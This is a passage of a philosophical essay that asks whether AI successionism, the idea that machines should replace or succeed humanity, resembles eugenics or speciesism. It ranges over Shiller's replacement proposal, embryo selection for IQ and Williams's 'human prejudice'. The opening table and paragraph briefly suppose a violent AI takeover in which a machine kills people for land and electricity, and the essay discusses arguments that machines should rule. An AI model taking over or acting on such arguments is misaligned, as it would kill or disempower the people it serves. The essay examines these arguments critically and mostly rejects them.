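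| Shiller's planned replacement (2017) | All humans, except perhaps a token number | Humanity, one couple at a time | Artificial offspring in place of biological ones | How good a life a being can have | They live out their lives in comfort |
| Violent AI takeover | All humans | A machine, after its builders took the risk | Killing people or taking what they need to live | None | They die |

The violent takeover is the worst of these for the people alive at the time, and also the least like eugenics. A machine could kill people for their land and electricity without thinking them inferior, just as a farmer can drain a pond without comparing himself with the newts. It is the people who would excuse the takeover who rank humans against machines. When a researcher at an AI company told a Vox reporter that he was "okay with" no humans surviving, he was judging that something in the machines would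 make up for the loss of humanity.

### Replacing everybody alike

Even Torres accepts that the older eugenicists favoured some groups of humans, while digital eugenicists would replace all humans. The difference matters morally because the people who drew up the old rankings repeatedly placed themselves at the top. Karl Pearson worried that capable people, among whom he surely counted himself, were having too few children. Shiller's proposal would end his own family line along with everyone else's, so nobody can accuse him of favouring people like himself.

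Fairness concerns how people share a loss, and sharing a loss more widely doesn't make it smaller. Suppose a government plans to sterilise the patients of one hospital, then decides to sterilise the whole country for the sake of equality. The patients can no longer complain of being singled out, but they still can't have children, and now nobody else in the country can either. The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a similar problem, which he called the levelling down objection, for people who value equality for its own sake. They seem to have to say that blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one respect.

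Replacing everyone would also make the mistake much harder to correct. In 2002 the governor of Virginia apologised for the state's sterilisations, and in 2015 its legislature agreed to pay each surviving victim $25,000. The apology and payments were late and the sums were small, but they were possible because Virginians were still there and had changed their minds. After a complete replacement, only the machines could conclude that it had been wrong. They might be able to grow new humans from stored cells, but those people would have to learn from the machines what a human family was.

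The comparison with eugenics fails here because eugenics singles people out. That is a distinct injury, and succession of Shiller's kind would not inflict it. This doesn't count in its favour, though, because succession would avoid the injury only by making everyone suffer the loss.

### Machines might really be better

Eugenicists were wrong about many of the people they condemned. When Virginia was preparing to sterilise Carrie Buck, a social worker testified that Buck's baby, Vivian, had a look that was "not quite normal". Vivian later made her school's honour roll. A successionist's claim that machines are more capable than humans, by contrast, could be true. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, and machines might some day surpass us at everything.

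Some eugenic claims were true. The German sterilisation law of 1933 covered Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder that a child with one affected parent has a one in two chance of inheriting. Doctors who sterilised people with the disease were right about the genetics but still did them a terrible wrong. Most eugenic claims were false, which made the programme worse, but even a correct diagnosis gave the state no right to operate on anyone. Similarly, showing that machines are cleverer than humans would not show what anyone may do to humans.

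Shiller can reply that he ranks lives by their quality, not by cleverness. He extends Savulescu's principle for choosing the best child to artificial offspring, and says it is morally irrelevant that they are made of silicon. He thinks Savulescu's principle would support most of his argument by itself. He adds a principle of his own mainly because it covers all later generations, whose gains would keep accumulating.

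The comparison with eugenics holds better where Shiller discusses diversity. He considers the objection that humans are worth keeping for the sake of diversity, even if their lives are imperfect. He answers that it may be unfair to create beings who are worse off just to make the world more varied, just as people can value disability without being allowed to cause it. The worse-off beings in this argument are healthy human babies, who take the place of disabled babies in the older debate. Yudkowsky made the same comparison when he wondered whether having ordinary children would be ethical in a transhuman age.

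Shiller also answers the objection that imperfection makes our lives deeper. He grants that struggle may be valuable, but thinks it extremely unlikely that evolution gave us just the right amount of misery. Designers could give artificial beings exactly the limits that suited them. This is a good answer to anyone who says that human life is already the best possible, but most people who want humanity to continue claim only that it is good enough. A parent can think the life of a child with asthma is good enough without believing that asthma makes it better.

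Samuel objects in the Vox article that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". Shiller could reply that the machines' lives would be valuable to the machines. That may be so, but until somebody builds them, only humans and animals stand to lose or gain anything. Shiller is open to disagreement, and says readers may treat his paper as a *reductio*, an argument whose unacceptable conclusion is a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

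### Consent instead of force

Some eugenic schemes, such as Muller's, were voluntary, so consent separates Shiller's plan from Virginia's forced sterilization of Carrie Buck but not from eugenics in general.

Shiller's plan, which rules out force, is the strongest version of the idea that machines should succeed humanity. A couple doesn't need anyone's permission to remain childless. If every couple on Earth freely made that choice, it would be hard to name a victim.

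Humanity would end voluntarily only if every couple chose not to have children. The Amish, a Christian community in North America that avoids much modern technology, number about 400,000 and double roughly every twenty years. If everyone else stopped having children and the Amish carried on at that rate, there would be more than 12 million of them after a century and about 400 million after two. No population grows so fast forever, but any group that kept having children would grow to some extent. Persuading only some people would therefore just change which humans exist. Ending humanity would require putting pressure on the communities that held out, most of them probably religious, and that would be eugenics of the old kind. Shiller says nobody should be barred from having children, so the replacement would probably never be complete.

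People can also consent to something they would much rather avoid. In Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, expects that many people who used embryo editing would do so reluctantly. He imagines a parent who has suffered racial discrimination and is offered a way to change the skin colour of their future child. The parent might find this abhorrent and still feel obliged to accept. People might stop having children just as reluctantly if machines did all the paid work and they could see no future for a child. Few of them would say they had chosen succession, even though nobody had forced them.

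Small private choices can also add up to a result that nobody chose. In *Optimized Offspring*, D'Agostino gives the example of Denmark, which began to offer all pregnant women free screening for Down syndrome in 2004. The government did not tell anyone to end a pregnancy, but most parents who received the diagnosis chose to, and the number of children born with the condition halved. China limited most families to one child from 1980 without telling them which sex to prefer, and enough parents chose sons that the country now has over 30 million more men than women. A Danish woman who consented to end her own pregnancy was not agreeing that half as many children should be born with Down syndrome.

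Hurlbut concludes that a technology which affects the whole species raises questions that individual customers can't settle, though collective decisions about births are also how Indiana and Virginia got their sterilisation laws. But a society can restrict what companies build and sell without telling any couple whether to have a baby. It can restrict machines meant to succeed humanity in the same way. People who want such machines can consent only for themselves, and the rest can refuse to let a company build them.

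### Made, not born

On a strict definition, AI succession cannot be eugenics, because a world without humans has no human heredity to improve. Critics who call it eugenics are using the word more loosely than that definition allows.

Successionists who call machines our children make this defence harder to use. Shiller wants us to choose "that our children be artificial, rather than natural". Danaher defines artificial offspring as beings that we construct, with a mixture of human and non-human qualities, though he doesn't say they should replace natural offspring. If machines are our children, then preferring them to biological babies is a decision about which children should exist, which is the decision eugenicists wanted to control. If they are just products, the charge of eugenics is weaker, but so is the argument that we should welcome their success as parents do.

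Heredity also limited the damage that eugenicists could do to the species, as distinct from the people they injured. Consider a condition that appears only in people who inherit two copies of a certain gene variant, one from each parent. If one person in 10,000 has the condition, the variant makes up about 1 per cent of all copies of that gene, and about one person in 50 carries a single copy without being ill. Suppose a state sterilises every affected person before they have children. If the variant's frequency is *q* at the start, after *n* generations it will be:

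*q* / (1 + *nq*)

If a recessive gene has a frequency of 0.01, sterilising everyone with the condition it causes would take 100 generations, or about 2,500 years, to halve that frequency. Progress is slow because 99 of every 100 copies are in healthy carriers, who are not sterilised. The Cambridge geneticist Reginald Punnett published a calculation of this kind in 1917, while American states were still passing sterilisation laws. The policy would work faster on a condition that needs only one copy of a gene, like Huntington's disease.

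The limits of heredity, which Bernal complained about, meant that even a successful eugenic state would have been populated by human beings, whose grandchildren could have repealed its laws. Machine succession doesn't have these limits, because engineers can copy a program in minutes, whereas a child takes years to grow up.

### How selection among humans returns

Succession treats everyone alike only if it happens to everyone at once. In most versions, somebody has to decide who is replaced first, who remains and what the successors will be like.

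The clearest example is Shiller's own exception, the token number of people he would keep for diversity. He doesn't say who would choose them or how. A committee might prefer healthy people, or gifted ones, or a sample of every nation, and each rule would determine whose family lines continued. Zoos that preserve rare animals record their ancestry and decide which ones should breed, because small populations become inbred. The guardians of a token human population might do the same. Shiller doesn't propose this, but his exception would give someone the job of making such choices.

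The builders would also be choosing traits. Shiller hopes for creatures who are "rational, intelligent, deeply caring, loyal, respectful, wise, good-humored, emotionally stable, and eternally healthy". Muller and his colleagues had a similar but shorter list in 1939, and they left the choice to millions of parents, whereas the staff of a few companies would decide what counts as loyal or wise in a machine that is then copied many times. Loyalty is particularly worrying, because it matters a great deal whom the machines would be loyal to. People from poor countries, and people whom designers seldom think about, would have less influence on such successors than they have on the next human generation.

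Merging with machines divides people more openly. Sam Altman wrote in 2017, as Mother Jones (2026) reports, that humans could be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a side branch of evolution, or work out what a successful merger looks like. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Altman was writing about the whole species, but any merger would presumably begin with surgery or equipment that somebody had to pay for. People who could not pay, or did not want to, would be left on the side branch. This would be close to Land's picture of a separating elite, with membership depending on money. Access could widen over time, as it did with mobile phones, which also began as a luxury. But a large increase in intelligence, unlike a phone, might make the first people to get it better at keeping it from everyone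 else.

A gradual takeover would not harm everyone equally either. Vox describes investors who support succession and also want to escape the control of democratic governments, in space colonies or company-run cities. Someone who owned shares in the machines and a house in such a city could live very well during the transition, while a lorry driver who lost his job would suffer from it without having agreed to it.

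### Embryo selection

Some companies now sell a service that lets parents choose embryos by predicted intelligence, which is much closer to eugenics than anything Shiller or Sutton proposes. Doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body, as in ordinary in vitro fertilisation (IVF), and take a few cells from each embryo. The company reads the DNA and adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to give each embryo a polygenic score, which predicts a trait such as height or IQ. The parents then decide which embryo to implant, and no one edits its genes.

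In September 2026 the New York company Nucleus Genomics announced new models with the slogan "AI is rapidly getting smarter. Now, humanity can too." According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), the company claims an expected gap of 14.3 IQ points between the best and worst of ten embryos. Parents who would otherwise have implanted an average embryo would gain about half of that, or 7 points, with ten embryos and about 5 points with five. A 2019 study in *Cell* estimated a gain of 2.5 points with five embryos and about 3 with ten.

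Most of the disagreement comes down to one number. The expected gain from picking the top-scoring embryo is roughly:

gain = *k* × *r* × *s*

- *k* is how far the best of a batch usually lies above the batch's average, in standard deviations. It grows slowly with the number of embryos.
- *r* is the correlation between the score and actual ability among siblings.
- *s* is the standard deviation of IQ among siblings, about 10.6 points if their IQs correlate at 0.5.

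Nucleus says its score accounts for about 19 per cent of the variance between siblings, a correlation (*r*) of about 0.44. The 2019 estimate corresponds to a score that accounts for about 4 per cent, an *r* of about 0.2.

| Embryos | *k* | Gain if the score explains 19 per cent | Gain if it explains 4 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.6 points | 1.2 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.4 points | 2.5 points |
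| 10 | 1.54 | 7.1 points | 3.3 points |

Nucleus's figures are therefore consistent with each other, and scores do improve as researchers study more people. But the 19 per cent is the company's own result, based on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry. Nucleus used a short reasoning test as a proxy for IQ and adjusted for the test's unreliability. Even if the figure is right, most of the difference between siblings remains unpredicted. A child from the best-scoring embryo could easily be less clever than one from the fourth-ranked embryo. An American advertising watchdog told Nucleus in the same month to stop implying that it could identify the smartest embryo, and Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that doctors should not yet use polygenic screening.

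Some of the criticism is less convincing. A geneticist argues in Truthout's *Reproductive Tech That Promises Smart Babies Is Peddling Soft Eugenics* that such scores are almost certainly inflated, because educated parents give their children books and good schools as well as genes. That is a serious problem for comparisons between children from different families, but a smaller one for comparisons between siblings, who mostly share the same home. The geneticist also objects that the service sets a biological standard for a good life that only the wealthy can meet, and this objection doesn't depend on the statistics.

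Embryo screening is eugenic in method, in the sense that people use heredity to decide which children are born. It also relies on the same measure as Terman and his colleagues. Nucleus's founder, Kian Sadeghi, told Mother Jones that there is no universal ideal and that parents must define the best child for themselves. Defenders of the industry add that a state ran Hitler's programme, whereas nobody forces parents to screen embryos. Both points are fair. The parents decide, the living lose nothing, and the only ones replaced are embryos that the same couple might have chosen instead.

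But some people in the embryo-screening business do hope to change the population. Jonathan Anomaly, who works for the screening company Herasight, worried in his 2018 paper "Defending Eugenics" that successful, well-educated women were having too few children, with bad effects on the gene pool. Galton and Julian Huxley had the same worry. Anomaly told Mother Jones that looking at an embryo's IQ score on its own is "borderline nonsense". His paper doesn't show what Herasight's customers think, and most of them may just want a healthy baby.

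The price of embryo selection limits who can use it. According to D'Agostino, one IVF cycle starts at about $15,000, and one company charges $2,500 for each embryo it screens. Nucleus sells both together for about $40,000. An investor in Nucleus from Peter Thiel's Founders Fund told the *Washington Post* that embryo selection would one day be "the trust fund". The scores also work less well for people without European ancestry, because most of the data comes from Europeans, so a Nigerian couple might pay the same for less useful scores. As with Wells's test of efficiency, applying the same rule to everyone would produce unequal results.

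D'Agostino fears that this will create a genetic class. When she interviewed Joseph Henrich, who studies how culture and genes shape each other, he doubted that selection would have lasting genetic effects unless the rich married only one another. He is probably right that no permanent caste would form, for the same reason that Land's elite would have trouble becoming a species. D'Agostino replies that a class needs only enough buyers, and she may be right for a single generation. Children of rich parents would then have a few extra IQ points on top of the schools and connections their parents already provide.

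### Smarter children as a defence against machines

Nucleus's slogan alludes to an argument that some advocates make seriously, that smarter humans could make AI safe. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute trying to find a way to keep advanced AI from destroying humanity, and concluded that neither he nor anyone else was clever enough. In 2024 he co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes genetic engineering of embryos, partly in the hope that the next generation will do better. Stephen Hsu, who co-founded one of the first screening companies, said that some of his clients had similar motives. The Daily Beast quotes him as calling them "committed to a long-term eugenics program" to create smarter humans, who would then make AI safe.

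Embryo selection meant to keep humans in charge is the opposite of successionism, yet it is closer to eugenics, and Hsu used that word without embarrassment. Galton would have recognised the practice of picking the highest-scoring of five embryos. Shiller's plan would have puzzled him, but it is the only one of the two that ends with no humans left. Resemblance to eugenics is therefore a poor guide to how much people stand to lose.

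Undark reports that IVF accounted for about 96,000 American births in 2023. If IQ has its usual distribution among these children, about 130 of them would score above 145. If every couple selected for IQ from ten embryos and gained the full 7 points that Nucleus claims, that number would rise to about 540 a year. With the gain of about 3 points that researchers estimated in 2019, it would rise to about 250. Hardly any couples have ten good embryos, so the actual increases would be smaller.

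An extra few hundred people a year could matter if two founders of Bootstrap Bio, a start-up that hoped to edit embryos for intelligence, were right to argue in 2023 that everyone's survival depends on "a few hundred engineers and mathematicians". But a baby born in 2027 will be 23 in 2050, so the plan helps only if dangerous AI takes decades to arrive. Benson-Tilsen thinks it may, and puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at about one in five. The children would also have to want to work on preventing one. Very clever people are building the machines that frighten him, and some of the children would probably join them.

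Bootstrap Bio has closed for lack of money, but other companies are still working on editing embryos. Editing could in principle change an embryo far more than selection can, because it isn't limited to the genetic variants the parents carry. In June 2025 about 100 people met in Berkeley to discuss embryo editing. One speaker, the biologist Max Berry, said that curing disease was hardly a reason to edit embryos, because couples can nearly always avoid a serious genetic disease by screening. His slide read "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement". American law in effect forbids implanting an edited embryo. Three scientific societies warned in 2025 that enhancement for a privileged few could create a new branch of human evolution, and thought it would take well over a decade just to understand the risks.

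The same investors often fund both AI and companies that screen or edit embryos. Mother Jones lists Thiel, Altman, Marc Andreessen and the Coinbase co-founder Brian Armstrong among them. This overlap may not mean much, because rich investors in California buy into most new industries. But Alexander Thomas, who wrote about Bernal and Haldane, told the magazine that the two interests share a theme, "the rejection of limitation".

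Malcolm Collins, an early investor in Bootstrap Bio, joins the two ideas more directly. He told Mother Jones that the synthetic side of humanity had turned on the organic side, put a gun to its head and said, "Okay, now prove your worth." Benson-Tilsen thinks humans need to be smarter to survive, for example because they might need to predict earthquakes better. Collins goes further and suggests that humans have to earn their survival by being good enough. A successionist would agree that humans face this test but expect us to fail it. Collins also says that the people he considers less intelligent are a growing share of the population and are making it harder for geniuses to do their work.

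Benson-Tilsen hopes that cheap technology will let every family have healthier and cleverer children. When Mother Jones asked him what would stop billionaire investors from taking control of it, he paused for a long time and admitted that he hadn't thought about it much.

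## Is preferring humans over machines a kind of racism?

Some successionists respond to the accusation of eugenics by saying that people who favour humans over machines make the racist's mistake of judging a mind by the kind of body it has. Vox reports that Daniel Faggella, for example, told his New York audience that it would be a mistake to tie morality forever to "23 chromosomes".

The best-known version of the charge comes from a quarrel between Larry Page and Elon Musk. According to IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'*, which relays a *New York Times* report, they argued at Musk's birthday party in 2015. Musk feared that intelligent machines would threaten humanity. Page called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to the digital life forms of the future. Astral Codex Ten quotes Musk's answer: "Well, yes, I am pro-human."

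Accounts of the quarrel differ. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, which Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* summarises, puts it at a birthday party in 2013. Musk told the story again in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that the company exists because Page called him a specieist (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship* adds that, in his telling, Page thought it would be "fine" for AI to wipe out humanity so long as AI survived. This version suited Musk, because he wanted the jury to believe that he had helped found OpenAI to protect humanity, and by then he ran a rival company. Fortune (2023) instead attributes the end of the friendship to Musk hiring Ilya Sutskever, one of Google's top AI scientists, for OpenAI. Max Tegmark also remembers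 the insult, so Page probably did use it.

### From animals to machines

Richard Ryder, a British psychologist, coined the word "speciesism" in 1970 in a leaflet against experiments on animals. Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Both compared speciesism with racism and sexism. *Science and Speciesism* identifies the principle behind their criticism, which is that comparable interests deserve equal consideration whatever the species of the being that has them. Extended to machines, the argument runs as follows:

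1. If two beings have comparable interests, we should give those interests equal weight, unless some relevant difference between the beings justifies treating them differently.
2. Race is not a relevant difference. A burn hurts a black child as much as a white one.
3. Species is not a relevant difference either. If a pig's pain is as bad for the pig as a child's is for the child, it matters as much.
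4. What a being is made of is no more relevant than its species.
5. So if an AI can suffer, or has other interests, we should give them the same weight as comparable human interests.

Someone could reject the third step, as Bernard Williams did. But even if every step is right, the conclusion is only about what we would owe an AI that had interests, and nobody knows how to tell whether an AI has them. It also doesn't follow that such an AI should rule or replace us.

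Singer's own defence of equality makes that harder to show. *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality* quotes him calling the principle of human equality "a prescription of how we should treat humans". He did not base the case against racism on people having equal abilities, because they don't, and because new evidence about abilities might turn up. If being clever doesn't make a person's pain count for more, it doesn't make a machine's interests count for more than ours either. An opponent of speciesism therefore has good reason to reject Richard Sutton's suggestion that smarter AIs should have more power.

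The argument needs a further premise to show that machines should succeed humanity. For control successionism, it might be that beings whose interests count equally are entitled to take charge. But people who campaigned against slavery wanted enslaved people to be free and to have the same rights as everyone else, which did not require white people to hand over the country. If conscious AIs existed and we kept them as property, the comparison with slavery would be serious. The remedy would be to share power with them, at least if they were not so much stronger than us that sharing became impossible. For experiential successionism, the premise would be something like Shiller's principle that we should replace ourselves with beings whose lives would go better. Someone can give every existing being equal weight and still reject that principle.

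Large numbers could partly make up for the missing premise. Suppose a company runs 80 billion copies of a conscious AI, about ten for every living person. If each copy's interests count as much as a person's, the copies' interests would outweigh humanity's in most conflicts over land or electricity, even if nobody claimed that the copies were superior. This seems to me the most worrying way the argument could lead towards succession. But it applies only once the copies exist. Until then they have no interests to neglect, and a society may decide how many to allow, much as a democracy would not let one family create a million voters overnight.

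### Williams and the aliens

Musk answered Page by stating a preference. In *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published after his death in 2003, the English philosopher Bernard Williams argued that such a preference can be reasonable. He agreed that humans have no special importance to the universe, because nothing does, but he denied that we must therefore be indifferent between ourselves and other creatures. When we put humans first, we need only mean that human beings are "more important to us".

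Williams thought that preferring humans differs from racism in its structure. People who discriminated by race or sex seldom thought "she's a woman" was reason enough. When challenged, they said that women or black people were less intelligent or less moral, which was false and helped to keep the system going. People who favour humans don't usually rely on claims like these. If we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send all the help we can without asking how clever they are. Williams admitted that this doesn't prove the preference innocent, since a critic can reply that it only shows how deep the prejudice goes.

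Singer would judge how serious it is to kill something by properties such as self-awareness and rationality, not by species. Williams asked why those properties should matter when being human should not. If they matter because we value them, we value being human too. If it is simply better that the universe should contain them, we are again imagining that the universe takes sides. This reply is too quick, because a person can judge from a human point of view that humans are not more important, as the teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* point out. Without a cosmic point of view, Williams and Singer both have to argue from the human one.

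Williams thought the only question about animals was how we should treat them, because they cannot ask for or understand justifications. AI systems can already produce arguments on their own behalf, whether or not they understand what they say. So the later part of his essay, in which he imagines intelligent aliens arriving on Earth, is more useful here than the part about animals.

If the aliens want to destroy us, Williams says, the case is fairly easy and we defend ourselves. The case is hard if they are benevolent, reasonable, moderately good-looking and much more experienced than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much loyalty to one's species or culture makes a society unstable, so they offer to run ours and to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Humans would divide into collaborators and resisters, and the resisters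 would campaign under a slogan like "Defend humanity". Williams thinks we would understand this appeal at once, because we already use the idea of loyalty to our species. We seldom have to state it, because no other creature on Earth can appeal to a loyalty of its own.

In a harder version of Williams's case, the aliens study our history and conclude that our prejudices are incurable and that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. Williams doubted that anyone who had renounced the human prejudice could be sure of a reason to object, because the objection might be one more self-serving prejudice. The only question left, he wrote, is "Which side are you on?" He was writing before successionism had a name, but the aliens who would manage us raise the issue of control successionism, and the aliens who would remove us raise something close to experiential successionism.

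Christopher Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016) quotes Singer's direct answer from 2009: "I'm on the side that does what is right." Singer thought it far-fetched that a fair judge would ever find that removing us was the only option. But if that really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he said, we should reject the instinct to stand by our species, as we reject the instinct to stand by our tribe. His position is consistent, and many people will find it appalling.

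Singer also rejected an argument of Williams's against utilitarians, who judge actions by how much suffering and happiness result. Williams thought that an observer who truly felt all the world's suffering at once would want to destroy the planet. Singer replied that the observer would take account of happiness too, and that only an extreme pessimist would assume the observer would still want to destroy the planet. Grau thinks the torment would overwhelm the pleasure in any observer who resembled a human being. Williams's worry was not entirely imaginary, since Tsiolkovsky concluded from the suffering of living things that most of them should be painlessly removed.

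Julian Savulescu took the comparison with racism further, arguing that species is an arbitrary matter of chromosomes and interbreeding. If we found out that half of the people we know are made of silicon, we probably wouldn't mind much, so species can't be what we care about. Grau answers that "human" in ordinary life doesn't mean what it means to a biologist, and that we would still think of our silicon neighbours as human. I find this convincing, but it implies that a being made of silicon could be one of us, which makes it harder to use Williams against machines. But an AI that a company trained last year hasn't grown up among us and shared our lives, as the neighbours in the example have.

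Savulescu's alternative also has a problem. He thinks being a person is what matters, and that this depends on capacities such as rationality and can come in degrees. Grau quotes him as accepting that on such a view "smarter people DO have more of a right to live". Giving up the moral distinction between humans and other minds for the sake of fairness can therefore lead to ranking human beings, as the eugenicists did. Singer's principle of equal consideration doesn't require such a ranking, but the traditional idea that every human counts, whatever their abilities, protects people with dementia or intellectual disabilities more reliably.

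Williams overstated how much the resisters need loyalty to their species. Aliens or machines that killed people, or ruled them without consent, would wrong those individuals, and someone with no special attachment to humanity could object on that ground. Loyalty matters more when nobody living is wronged, as in Shiller's plan for a gradual and voluntary replacement. An opponent of that plan who thinks the machines' lives would be better may have few other reasons to object.

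### Family and lineage

In *Why I am not a successionist*, the AI researcher Nina Panickssery agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans. She openly bases her objection to successionism on "a preference toward my own kind", which she compares to preferring her family to strangers with similar traits. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She criticises successionists for denying this preference altogether, and for asking us to choose our own extinction when we could avoid it.

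She does not want humans to stay as they are, and accepts very gradual improvement in which each generation comes from the last and nobody is replaced at any particular moment, as when our ape ancestors slowly became human. She contrasts this with an imaginary case in which chimpanzees farm llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. Even if the llamas were better than the chimpanzees in every way, the chimpanzees would still have lost.

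A commenter replied that he has an inborn urge to hurt people who oppose him and works hard to suppress it, so a preference being inborn doesn't show that we should act on it. That is right, but Panickssery needs biology only to explain the preference, not to justify it. Love for one's family is also inborn, and most people endorse it when they think about it. She made a more useful claim in the discussion below the essay, where she said she doesn't expect strangers to prefer her family to theirs, but does expect them to agree that everyone should be free to prefer their own.

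Other opponents of successionism defend what they call territoriality. On this view, people are entitled to own their part of the universe, defend it against attack, and have goals without justifying them in objective terms. They and their lineage may keep living and holding power even if somebody claims to have proved that something else would be better. These opponents call the successionist demand for objective justification "cosmo-eugenicist" because it makes a family line's right to continue depend on its score.

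One reader objected that this comes close to saying that might makes right. If people may pursue their goals without justifying them, the founders of AI companies may build the powerful machines they want, and the machines may pursue their own goals too, which could include claiming the whole universe as their territory. Humans would have the better claim only because they hold power now, and they would lose it to anyone stronger. The reader added that a rule against aggression might not help, since machines could come to own everything through trade without violating anyone's property rights.

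The first half of the objection succeeds only against a territoriality without limits. A householder who says "I may defend my home" need not accept that a burglar may take it, because both can be bound by a rule that people keep what is theirs. But that rule is a moral claim about everybody, so its defenders have to justify it after all. The point about trade is harder to answer. Moravec expected robots to price humans out of existence in a free market, and a right to one's own territory gives little protection to someone who has had to sell it. Defenders would need political limits on what anyone may sell or own.

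### Loyalty to a race and loyalty to a species

Loyalty to a lineage also has a racist history. Karl Pearson wanted white settlers to drive out other peoples so that their own "stock" would remain pure. The Christchurch gunman called his manifesto "The Great Replacement", after the conspiracy theory that non-white immigrants are being brought in to replace white Europeans. Panickssery and the defenders of territoriality do not advocate anything like this, but they too fear that others will replace their kind and value descent for its own sake.

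Williams's point that few racists have treated race alone as a reason doesn't help them much either. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah distinguishes extrinsic racism, which relies on alleged differences between races, from intrinsic racism, which values members of one race more simply because they belong to it. Oxford University Press' *Kwame Anthony Appiah*, a set of study questions on his work, notes that people may defend intrinsic racism by comparing a race to a family, and that he finds this unconvincing. Panickssery's comparison has the same form, so she needs to explain why it works for a species but not for a race.

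In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (2016), Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu consider what could justify favouring humans. Suppose you can save either two people drowning on one side of a pier or one person drowning on the other. Most of us would let you save the one if he were your brother, but not if he merely belonged to your race. They conclude that favouring members of a group is justified only if attachment to the group is valuable in some way. Even then, they think, partiality for humanity could at most limit how far we change ourselves.

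Race loyalty fails this test partly because it divides people who live in the same towns and depend on one another, and denies some of them things they have as strong a claim to as anyone else. Loyalty to all humans asks people to care about strangers of every race, and it underlies the idea of human rights that opponents of racism have relied on. It can still wrong conscious beings that aren't human. It has wronged animals badly, and Williams conceded that critics of speciesism often have a point about particular policies. If AIs become conscious, it could wrong them as well.

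What people use the loyalty for also matters. Williams noticed that critics tend to oppose group loyalty in dominant groups but accept it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. Few people object when a small nation tries to keep its language alive, though many would object if a large one suppressed its neighbours' languages. Humans are currently the dominant group, since we build, sell and delete AI systems. If those systems could suffer, "they aren't human" would be as poor an excuse for cruelty as "they aren't white". If much stronger machines ruled over us, humans would be in the small nation's position, and could wish to survive as a people without feeling contempt for anybody.

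The philosopher G. A. Cohen offered a way to defend that wish without appealing to ancestry. He thought we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something more valuable. Pugh and colleagues illustrate this with the Great Pyramid. If we could build a grander pyramid only by destroying the original, many people would keep the original while accepting that the new one would be better. Cohen allowed that a large enough gain could outweigh this reason, and Pugh and colleagues suspect that it may be only a bias towards what we are used to. But Cohen's argument applies equally to every existing people, so nobody could use it to justify preferring one race to another. It would also apply to conscious machines once they existed, and would then give humans a reason not to replace them.

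## Does an idea's ancestry count against it?

Successionism could be true even if every successionist had taken the idea from eugenicists. The historical evidence doesn't show this for most of them. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy, where "genetic" refers to origins, not genes.

The American philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel introduced the term "genetic fallacy" in 1934. Four years later Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, published a book that separated how someone arrives at a theory from whether it is justified. Amia Srinivasan notes in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (2019) that he seems to have been answering the Nazis, who condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his own. He had lost his post in Berlin in 1933 and wrote the book in exile in Istanbul. The Nazis judged theories as they judged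 people, by descent, so opponents of eugenics have a particular reason not to do the same.

### The argument from descent

The simplest version of the critics' argument commits the fallacy:

1. Successionism descends from eugenics.
2. Eugenics was false and did terrible harm.
3. Any view that descends from a false and harmful one is false.
4. So successionism is false.

An idea can be true even if it is "rooted in eugenics", though readers who learn of such roots may well take them as a refutation. Few critics would state that inference outright. *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), an essay by the philosopher Maarten Boudry on the Blog of the APA, gives the example of smoking. Nazi Germany restricted smoking in public, and German scientists were among the first to link it with cancer. The tobacco industry later used this history against smoking bans in other countries, but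 smoking would cause cancer even if the Nazi party had never existed.

The second premise is too crude. Eugenics included many claims, and some were true, such as the claim that Huntington's disease runs in families. A later view might draw on only the true ones.

### Two other descendants of eugenics

Francis Galton developed two basic tools of statistics, correlation and regression, while studying heredity, the subject on which he founded eugenics. In 1886 he published a study of the heights of 928 adult children and their parents. When the parents were about three inches taller than average, their children were only about two inches taller. Statisticians now call this regression to the mean, and they can derive it without mentioning families at all. If *x* and *y* are two measurements, each expressed in standard deviations from its average, the best straight-line prediction of one from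 the other is:

predicted *y* = *r* × *x*

Here *r* is the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. If *r* is 0.5, someone who scores two standard deviations above average on one test should score about one above average on another.

Galton partly misunderstood his discovery, regression to the mean. He thought that children fall back towards the average because they inherit from remoter ancestors as well as from their parents. But the same thing happens when a doctor picks out patients with very high blood pressure and measures them again. Their readings usually fall even without treatment, which is one reason drug trials need a comparison group. Anyone can check the mathematics, so Galton's motives don't count against it. Researchers who doubt companies' claims about embryo selection rely on correlations too.

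Parts of the birth-control movement also have eugenic ancestry. Margaret Sanger, who opened the first American birth-control clinic in 1916, argued that contraception would reduce births among the "unfit", and H. G. Wells wrote the introduction to her book *The Pivot of Civilization* (1922). Marie Stopes, who opened Britain's first birth-control clinic in 1921, left it to the Eugenics Society. But a woman who uses contraception to avoid pregnancy has a reason that doesn't depend on eugenics.

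The history is still useful because it shows people what to watch for. In 1973 a federally funded clinic in Montgomery, Alabama, arranged for surgeons to sterilise two black sisters, Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, who were 14 and 12. Their mother, who could not read, had marked a consent form with an X, believing it was for contraceptive injections. Someone who knew the history of eugenics would have had reason to ask who was really making such decisions.

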